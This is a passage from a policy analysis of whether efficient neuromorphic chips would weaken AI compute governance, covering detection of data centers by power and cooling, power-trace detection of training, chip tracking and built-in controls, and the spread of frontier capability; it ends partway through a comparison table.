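If a country can make its own neuromorphic chips, export controls will not stop it from building a large AI system, and other governments will need another way to find that system. Under many proposed AI agreements, they would look for its electricity use. On current GPUs, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 megawatts (MW) for 100 days, only slightly more than the size at which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. A small gain in efficiency would bring this run below that size. A run that filled one of today's largest sites would have to become about 80 times more efficient to fall below it.

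### Finding data centers by their heat and power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large AI data center usually has cooling equipment on its roof or around its walls. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation also help to distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count the cooling units in satellite images and calculate

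IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, which almost exactly matched a permit. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger when they misidentify equipment. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

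Finding a site is harder than measuring it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

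*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a test in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed every one below it. The evidence is thin, since the test included only four smaller sites, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a limit near 10 MW also has a physical basis, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt (kW) site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

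Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 meters that shows activity inside a large data center in Texas. The method's main weakness is that heat gives little indication of what the chips are computing. The data center in SatVu's image, for example, mines bitcoin.

A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but the load may come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine rather than AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. An operator can also avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

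### The EU's reporting rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators in the European Union to report on data centers whose installed servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power demand of at least 500 kW. By May 15 each year, operators must report each site's owner, location and energy use for the previous calendar year to a European database.

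The European Commission is adding an energy label, similar to those on household appliances. A July 2026 draft kept the 500 kW threshold, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). It let smaller sites take part voluntarily and exempted data centers that support defense and civil protection. The Commission published its regulation in September, and Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to respond. Under the July draft, the first labels were due by August 15, 2027.

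These rules are about energy efficiency and would be a poor way to detect a training run. A yearly energy total doesn't show what the chips computed. If a developer trained a model between January and April 2026, the electricity would not have to appear in a report until May 2027. The Commission and national governments can see the figures for individual sites but must keep them confidential, so outside researchers get only national and EU totals. The rules also exempt defense sites, where a government might hide a project.

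### Telling training from inference

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection and found no study of how often it would raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) later provided false alarm figures, but only for simulated data centers.

Their method relies on a rhythm in the power draw of ordinary large-scale training. The chips compute for part of each step, then draw less power while they exchange gradients, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the researchers used a sonar algorithm that tracks a changing frequency. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected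 at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The team also tested eight ways for an operator to hide training. Only enormous variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training a model equally well this way also took 93 to 267% more compute. Any other machine whose load rises and falls in a similar cycle would also trigger the detector, and nobody has yet tested it at a real data center.

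A meter closer to the chip can pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, which is similar to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power during the optimizer update at the end of each step, probably because the chip is waiting for memory.

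The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. The best disguise mixed small weight updates into a stream of inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected this one 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip in power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) repeated the basic experiment with 300 recordings and got an F1 score of 0.933, close to the original 0.955 (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms).

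*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the GPU's own power and activity readings instead of a probe. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method was 98.2% accurate on average but only 42.6% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. They also warn that an operator could fake the readings.

All of these signs come from the way GPUs train, so they might not carry over to neuromorphic chips. Grade 2 hardware (more efficient training by backpropagation) would still have to combine gradients after each batch, so the rhythm would probably remain, perhaps at a different frequency. The dip during the optimizer update could be smaller, because a chip with memory beside its arithmetic circuits spends less time waiting for data. With a Grade 3 learning method, each connection might adjust itself as signals arrive, with no shared step or separate update. Training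 could then look much like inference, and a verifier could tell that a large machine was running but not whether it was training a model.

### How much power a training run needs

Power and computation are related by

operations = power × time × efficiency × utilization.

Efficiency is the hardware's peak number of operations per second for each watt, and utilization is again the share of that peak in use. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in 100 days at 40% utilization. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the hardware needs a peak speed of

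10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the developer needs about 2,900 of them. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 2 MW. The figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* imply 1.3 kW per H100 when servers and other equipment are included, which brings the total to about 3.8 MW.

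By Intel's peak figures, 145 Hala Points would reach the same speed and draw only about 380 kW. A data center containing only these machines would fall below the EU's reporting threshold. But no such machine can train a frontier model today, and the peak speed appears to count operations that the hardware skips. At Intel's figure of 380 trillion synapses per second, the run would need 10 to 20 MW, depending on whether each synapse counts as two operations or one. The H100s alone would draw a fifth to a tenth as much.

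The H100 is also an outdated basis for comparison. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 1.019 million H100s, or about 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI measures this capacity at 8-bit precision, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. At that precision, the developer needs the equivalent of about 1,460 H100s, which would draw 1.2 MW at Abilene's efficiency. Even by its most favorable figures, Hala Point's apparent advantage over current GPUs is therefore only about threefold.

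A developer could already get below the EU reporting threshold without new hardware by training more slowly. If the same run took about eight months instead of 100 days, it would need only 500 kW on current GPUs. But the threshold applies to a whole data center, so the developer would have to use a small site of its own. A large data center would still have to report and would still be visible to satellites, but its other work would hide a small training run.

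### The efficiency gain that would hide a frontier run

The table gives the IT power that training runs of three sizes would need at Abilene's efficiency, and how many times more efficient the hardware would have to be to bring each run below a given limit. The limits are 10 MW, where satellite detection becomes unreliable; 500 kW, below which the EU reporting duty no longer applies; and 100 kW, where Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive sign. All three runs take 100 days at 40% utilization.

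| Training run | Power on current GPUs | Gain to reach 10 MW | Gain to reach 500 kW | Gain to reach 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 1.2 MW | Already below | 2.4 times | 12 times |
| 10^26 operations | 12 MW | 1.2 times | 24 times | 120 times |
| 7 × 10^27 operations (all of Abilene) | 824 MW | 82 times | 1,600 times | 8,200 times |

The largest runs today probably fall between the last two rows. These figures are rough, since satellite estimates of a site's power can be wrong by a factor of 1.4. The gain of 1.2 times for a run of 10^26 operations is well within that error, so such a run is already near the limit of what satellites can detect.

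Measured gains are much smaller than most of those in the table, and almost all were measured on inference. If training could match NorthPole's 2- to 9-fold saving over older GPUs serving several users, the power draw of a run of 10^26 operations would drop below 10 MW but stay above 500 kW. Even the 72.7-fold saving over an H100 serving a single user would leave the Abilene-sized run drawing 11 MW.

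Nobody has measured any energy saving from training a language model on neuromorphic hardware. The closest measurement is a threefold energy saving on SpiNNaker2 when training a network with 960 weights.

Ordinary chips may weaken power monitoring before neuromorphic chips do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the power needed for a 100-day training run of 10^25 operations would drop below 500 kW in a little under two years. A neuromorphic breakthrough would bring forward a problem that regulators face anyway.

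### Would developers spend the savings on more computation?

The usual reply is that efficient hardware will not eliminate large sites, because developers will use it to train larger models. The expected growth of one Google site supports this. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of IT power. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW. Power per H100-equivalent would fall by almost two-thirds, but the site's total power would rise by two-thirds.

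The same trend applies to single training runs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows 1.6 times a year, and training time and utilization stay the same, the power needed for the largest run grows by

5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 3.1 times a year.

At that pace, growth would cancel out a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency in about two years and a hundredfold gain in about four.

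Whether more efficient chips lead to larger training runs depends on whether developers can afford the extra computation. If the grid connection limits a site's size, the operator has a strong reason to install enough of the more efficient chips to use its full capacity. If money is the limit, saving electricity helps less, because most of the cost is equipment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. Neuromorphic chips that saved power but cost more per operation might not lead to larger training runs.

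A more serious objection is that a secret project need not grow. Commercial developers compete to have the best model, but a government that wants a particular capability could stop when it has enough computation and use the whole energy saving to run a smaller, less visible site. The growth of commercial sites such as Abilene would not help inspectors find it. The project would fall further behind the frontier each year. That might make it harmless if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but a delay of a few years matters little if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself.

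Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an international agreement do. They think even sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if the operator took care to hide them. One of the agreements they review would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. On current GPUs, a 100-day run of that size draws only about 120 kW, so power monitoring could not enforce the limit even without neuromorphic chips.

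### Other signs of a hidden project

Cooling equipment would be little help in finding large AI training if electricity use fell, because computers that use less power give off less heat and need less cooling. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, including underground, but inspectors have to place them near a site they already suspect.

Network traffic is not a much better sign of large training runs. The heaviest traffic in a run is the exchange of gradients, which never reaches the public internet if the run stays inside a single data center. Outside traffic, such as dataset downloads, is modest, and an operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the training network. A developer who split a run between several small sites would have to send much more data between them, and investigators could look for that traffic.

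Chip purchases are a more promising sign than electricity use, because a machine that draws little power may still contain many chips. The 145 Hala Points in the example would hold about 167,000 Loihi 2 chips, with roughly twice the silicon area of the 2,900 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those counts cover conventional AI chips, so investigators would need similar records for neuromorphic ones.

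Cloud companies' billing records also show who is using large numbers of chips and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover machines that developers own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also looking at documents from the suppliers of other data-center parts. A small, efficient site would need fewer specialized parts, so its suppliers would have fewer documents.

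Staffing is the sign of large AI training that depends least on the type of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programs could work even if a developer split its work between fairly small clusters. A smaller site needs fewer technicians, so fewer people could reveal the project. But a secret neuromorphic project would also need researchers who could train a large model on a new kind of chip. Few people have that experience today, and intelligence agencies could notice if several of them stopped publishing or moved to the same employer.

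## Tracking chips and building controls into them

Investigators could find a hidden AI project much more easily if they already knew who owned the chips. Regulators could keep records of individual chips after sale, or require designers to build controls into them. Digital spiking chips could carry most of these controls after some redesign. Analog arrays are harder to check, mainly because two readings of the same weights can differ. Any chip, spiking or not, would be harder to track if it were cheap and sold in large numbers.

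### The tools and how ready they are

A chip registry gives each chip a unique identifier and records its owner and location from the factory until disposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide registry of this kind.

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner claims. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of t seconds means that the chip's distance d from the server is at most

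d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometers. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds this method feasible and fairly cheap to add in software. It is harder to fool than GPS but much less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not always from neighboring Singapore.

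Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about what it is and what software it runs. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting. Researchers have proposed extending this to training. The chip would regularly save a hash of the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the weights changes. An inspector could later rerun part of the training to see whether it produces the same results.

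Metering counts the operations a chip performs. In one design, each chip has an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and the chip stops working unless a regulator renews its license. The H100 already counts operations and memory accesses, but its designers meant those counters for debugging. Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat.

Limits on linking chips would stop people from combining many of them into a large training cluster. A "fixed set" rule, for example, would let a chip exchange data quickly only with an approved group of other chips.

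Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware-level tools on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. In April 2026 it rated these five as follows.

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Registry | Near-term |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Attestation | Near-term using existing commercial features; needs research to resist governments |
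| On-chip metering | Needs research |
| Limits on linking chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term as a limit on cluster size |

The ratings apply to conventional AI hardware. Ansari acknowledges that the taxonomy does not systematically address neuromorphic chips.

### The Chip Security Act

American interest in tracking chips comes mainly from concern about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview about a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that assessed five ways to check a chip's location. The study found that only physical inspections and timed signals were secure, accurate, verifiable and repeatable enough. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios it simulated, timed signals found at least as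 many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department could require timed signals or accept only periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection.

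The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with a bill on chip sales and another on chipmaking equipment, but had not yet released the final text.

Chipmakers have disagreed about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could implement the requirements. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity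 of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

None of this would apply to today's neuromorphic chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Act, as introduced, applied to chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090. Loihi 2 and NorthPole both fall below the limits in 3A090. If the final text keeps that scope, the Act could cover a much faster neuromorphic chip without any change to the law.

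### What the tools assume about a chip

| Assumption | Needed for | Digital spiking chip | Analog array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, expensive chips | Registries, location checks | Depends on price and volume | Depends on price and volume |
| Few designers and factories | All built-in controls | Depends on the market | Depends on the market, but older factories can make them |
| Secure keys and firmware | Location checks, attestation, licenses | Can meet it | Only with added digital circuits |
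| A clock and operation counters | Metering | Can count events instead | Has no individual operations to count |
| Weights that inspectors can read and hash | Attestation of the model, training records | Meets it while learning is off | Does not meet it |

Going by Intel's headline speed for Loihi 2, about 115 of the chips would match the export-control rating of one H100, compared with about 10 NorthPole chips. A registry of individual chips would therefore need more than a million entries for a Loihi 2 cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out how hard it is to account for millions of individual chips at every stage of the supply chain. Regulators could instead register whole machines, with one entry for all 1,152 chips in a Hala Point, but the owner could take the machine apart.

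If tracking cost $20 per chip, it would add less than 0.1% to the price of a $30,000 GPU but double the price of a $20 sensor chip. Many small devices also spend long periods offline, when they cannot respond to a server. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not scale even for GPUs, and that knowing a chip's location does little to identify its user. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about location applies equally to neuromorphic chips.

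Secure keys are a smaller problem. The server times the signal, so a chip that has no clock and works only when spikes arrive can still take part. It needs a small digital circuit that can sign a reply quickly, because a one-millisecond delay would add 150 kilometers to the estimated maximum distance. Loihi 2 systems already include conventional processor cores that could do this.

An analog chip could use its digital controller to answer the server, but this would work only if the two are hard to separate. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the controller behind to answer and ship the analog arrays elsewhere. Small devices are also easier for their owners to tamper with than chips in a guarded data center. Ansari notes that researchers keep finding flaws in the secure areas of embedded processors.

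An inspector can hash the weights on a digital spiking chip just as on a GPU, provided the weights stay fixed. If the chip learns as it runs, its weights stop matching the old hash after the first update. The inspector could pause learning and take a new hash, but comparing the two would show only that the weights had changed.

In an analog array, even fixed weights are hard to hash. If a chip has a billion memristors and the circuit misreads one in a billion, two readings of an unchanged chip would usually differ. Each analog chip also needs its own fine-tuning, so copies of the same model would have different hashes. An inspector could accept readings close enough to a reference file, but a tolerance wide enough for noise would also hide small deliberate changes.

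The differences between devices could help a registry, though. Ansari mentions identifying chips by tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy. Memristors vary a great deal, so an array's pattern of variation could serve as a serial number if it stayed recognizable as the devices drifted.

Limits on linking chips also rest on the assumption that large AI workloads need fast connections. Ansari discusses a proposal to restrict data exchange outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A Loihi 2 spike message takes 3 bytes, so that limit would allow more than 300 million spikes per second. A million neurons each firing 100 times per second would send only 100 million, even if every spike left the chip.

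Training by backpropagation would still run into the limit. Sending a trillion-parameter model's 2 terabytes of gradients over a single connection at that speed would take more than half an hour per update. A brain-like method that exchanged only spikes (Grade 3) might avoid the delay. Conventional developers are also finding ways around it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

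### Counters, energy ceilings and audit logs

The simplest way to adapt metering is to count synaptic operations. At Intel's stated rate for Hala Point, each of the 128 cores in a Loihi 2 chip performs about 2.6 billion of these operations per second. A 64-bit counter in each core would take more than 200 years to fill up at that rate, so the hardware could be very small. A secure counter would also give a cloud company the executed count, but a regulator who wanted the dense-equivalent count would still need to know the network's shape.

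On an analog chip, the meter could count converter readings, but a regulator would still have to convert them into operations.

Kashif and colleagues suggest "hardwired energy ceilings" for neuromorphic chips. A ceiling would be hard to evade without altering the hardware, but it would be a poor limit on computation, because more efficient chips do more work within the same ceiling and a developer could buy more chips. A hard cutoff could also be dangerous in a medical device or a car, two of the uses Kashif and colleagues expect.

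They also want regulators to require makers of chips for small devices to publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard test. They give figures of about 0.0025 millijoules for recognizing a handwritten digit on Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. The Loihi 2 figure matches what Renner and colleagues measured on the first Loihi. The test measures a chip's efficiency, but recognizing digits more efficiently doesn't make a chip more dangerous.

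Audit logs look more useful. Kashif and colleagues propose keeping them in a secure part of the chip. Recording every weight change would produce too much data for a small device. If 1% of Loihi 2's 120 million connections changed each second and each record took 5 bytes, the log would grow by about 500 gigabytes a day. Saving the chip's entire 25-megabyte memory once an hour would take only 0.6 gigabytes a day, but the log would miss any change the chip reversed before the next save.

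### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a more compact record of learning. They explain that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a connection. The weight-change ratio is

WTR = ΔW_flags ÷ W_total,

where ΔW_flags is the number of weights that changed during a period and W_total is the total number of connections.

A chip with a million connections might report the ratio of changed weights to total weights after every 1,000 inputs. If 200 weights change, the ratio is 0.02% and the model is almost frozen. If 150,000 change in the next period, the ratio jumps to 15%. Kashif and colleagues say that such a jump could mean the chip is adapting, its surroundings have changed or someone has tampered with it. A regulator could require the chip to slow down or isolate the model above a set ratio, without anyone having to disclose the weights.

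Counting flags can overstate how many weights have changed, because a weight raises a new flag each time it changes. If 10,000 out of 1 million weights each changed 200 times, the chip would raise 2 million flags. The ratio of flags to weights would be 2, although only 1% of the weights had changed. To count each weight only once, the chip would need to store a bit for every connection. On Loihi 2 that would take up to 15 megabytes, more than half of its memory.

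The ratio would probably detect large-scale training well. Backpropagation changes most weights at every update, so thousands of chips in one building would all report high ratios. This could be valuable if a new learning method removed the rhythm in power use that reveals GPU training. It could also expose a customer who trained models on chips licensed only for inference.

It would miss slower or more selective changes. In the quiet period above, 0.02% of the weights changed. If different weights changed each time, the chip could rewrite the whole network in 5,000 periods, or about 14 hours at 100 inputs per second, without raising an alarm. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior through a small set of weights. The ratio does not measure how much each weight moved or what the model learned.

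The most serious gap is that an operator could load an entirely different model from outside. Loading a model doesn't use a learning rule, so it would raise no flags and the ratio would stay at zero. The ratio would also stay at zero on a chip like NorthPole, which only runs models trained elsewhere, however capable those models were. Hashes would detect a replaced model on a digital chip, so the two checks work better together.

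The ratio could be misleading on analog hardware. Drift changes the weights without triggering a flag, and routinely rewriting the weights to correct the drift would trigger flags even though the chip had learned nothing.

### When to add controls

Controls are easiest to build into a technology before it has many makers and millions of chips in use. Ansari cites an estimate that developing controls built into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A program that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing could become too dispersed for such controls sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

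Neuromorphic chips could avoid much of the second delay, because there are few old ones to replace. Early controls might also reach most of the Western industry through a handful of companies and universities. But a US requirement would have little effect in China, where researchers already make memristor chips at 40 nanometers.

The cost of these controls would fall mostly on small firms. One design for metering and off-switches spreads up to 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across a chip. At most, the blocks would use about 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100 but 17% of the 2.3 billion in Loihi 2. A small chip could use fewer blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to defeat. If designing and certifying the controls cost $2 million, a company selling a million chips would pay $2 for each, while a start-up making 1,000 would pay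 $2,000.

Kashif and colleagues say that neuromorphic suppliers still make chips in small numbers, and warn that separate certification in each country would raise prices and reduce the number of suppliers. Early rules could therefore protect large companies from competition and slow the spread of low-power hardware.

Another risk is building in the wrong control. Nobody knows which brain-like learning method will succeed, if any does, and a counter designed for the spikes in today's chips might not measure what matters in later ones. Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature controls before requiring them.

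Regulators could reasonably start with a unique identifier, a secure key and an open standard for event counters, since these cost little and engineers could also use them for testing. Small production runs could be exempt until the total computing capacity a company had sold reached a set threshold. Regulators can wait to require off-switches and energy ceilings until neuromorphic chips are powerful enough to justify them, provided designers leave room for them now.

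## Whether cheaper computation would spread frontier capability

Registries and built-in controls are practical only if regulators have few developers to watch. Compute governance therefore needs frontier capability to stay expensive, even if computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that an H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's flagship AI chip in 2016. Even so, few companies could afford frontier training, because the leaders kept spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

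### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens when training becomes cheaper. A developer who spends i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, and the training algorithm f_a turns those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper hardware (Grade 2) improves f_h, while a better learning method (Grade 3) improves f_a. Either change has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level for the same money.

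Suppose $1 million buys 10^24 operations, and a new chip then makes computation 100 times cheaper.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Operations before the new chip | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| Operations after the new chip | 10^26 | 10^29 |

Training a model with 10^26 operations used to cost $100 million. It now costs $1 million, so the small developer can do it. The large developer still has 1,000 times as much computation as the small one and can train a better model. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training computation, using 100 times as much computation cuts each developer's loss by about a fifth.

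Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations needed to train a model, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would still apply to the small developer's model. But far more organizations can spend $1 million than $100 million, and the RAISE Act's revenue limit would exempt many of the newcomers from New York's penalties.

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first. That gives them time to warn governments and build defenses, such as tools that find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But a lead matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. Attackers may also have a built-in advantage in some fields. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone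 designed with a weaker model.

This analysis covers developers who train their own models. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone gains access at once. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Cheaper inference (Grade 1) would let people run more copies of such models, or larger ones, but would not help them train a new one.

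### Who would benefit first

Neuromorphic designers mainly promise to save energy, and electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 MW. Developers typically stop using a chip for frontier models about 3.9 years after its release. Running Colossus at full power for that long, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $820 million. A chip that used no electricity but cost the same to buy would save only about a tenth of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

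The new chip would also save on cooling and power equipment. By Epoch AI's capital-cost figures, everything except servers and networks costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, or $3.6 billion for a site of this size. Even if the chip eliminated that entire cost, training would become only about 1.6 times cheaper. A 100-fold saving would have to come from much cheaper chips, perhaps memristors made in older factories, or from a method that needs fewer operations.

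The company that owned such a chip might not sell it. Pilz and colleagues point out that Google, Meta and Amazon design chips for themselves, which gives their own teams lower costs and earlier access. Google began using its TPU chips in 2015 but, according to Epoch AI, has only recently started selling them directly to other companies. In late 2025, Google got about 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers got from the GB300. Much of the difference probably comes from Nvidia's profit margin, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

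If the owner did sell, supply would probably be short at first. Most major AI companies already want more chips than they can buy. The seller could charge slightly less than the same computation costs on GPUs and keep most of the saving until production caught up. But neuromorphic chips might avoid some of the usual shortages. NorthPole doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, and memristor chips don't need TSMC's most advanced production lines.

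New chips can spread quickly if they work with what customers already have. Nvidia's GB200 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024. Two quarters later, the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, accounted for 60% of spending on the chips Epoch AI tracks. Neuromorphic hardware has moved much more slowly. IBM introduced its TrueNorth chip in 2014, and the system it described in 2025 was a single rack of 288 NorthPole cards. Even with a finished chip, a developer needs about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data center.

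Existing software gives GPUs much of their advantage. Epoch AI warns that a chip's real performance depends heavily on software support and can differ substantially from its specifications. The H100 ran about 30 times slower in the Loihi 2 team's tests than in IBM's, probably because the software was unoptimized. Poor software could therefore cancel out a hardware advantage of that size.

Small developers would find that software hardest to write. If adapting a training system to a new chip cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the large developer's budget but cost 20 times the small developer's. Free software would remove this barrier, and AI may make such software cheaper to write. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

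This suggests that the performance effect would come first and wider access some years later. Countries that cannot freely buy GPUs are the main exception. Their problem is supply, so a chip they could make themselves would help even if it were no cheaper than a GPU. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

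Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they were equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which implies a total for China of about 2 million. The chip company Broadcom shipped that much capacity in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A good neuromorphic training chip made in China could therefore matter more to a few well-funded Chinese developers than to thousands of small developers elsewhere.

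### Comparison with ordinary progress

Conventional chips and training methods also keep improving. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

Estimates of software progress, meaning better algorithms and training data, vary much more:

- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.
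- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times a year, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices.
- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone has needed to reach a given capability. This comes closest to measuring the access effect.

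| Source of improvement | Gain per year | Time to reach a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
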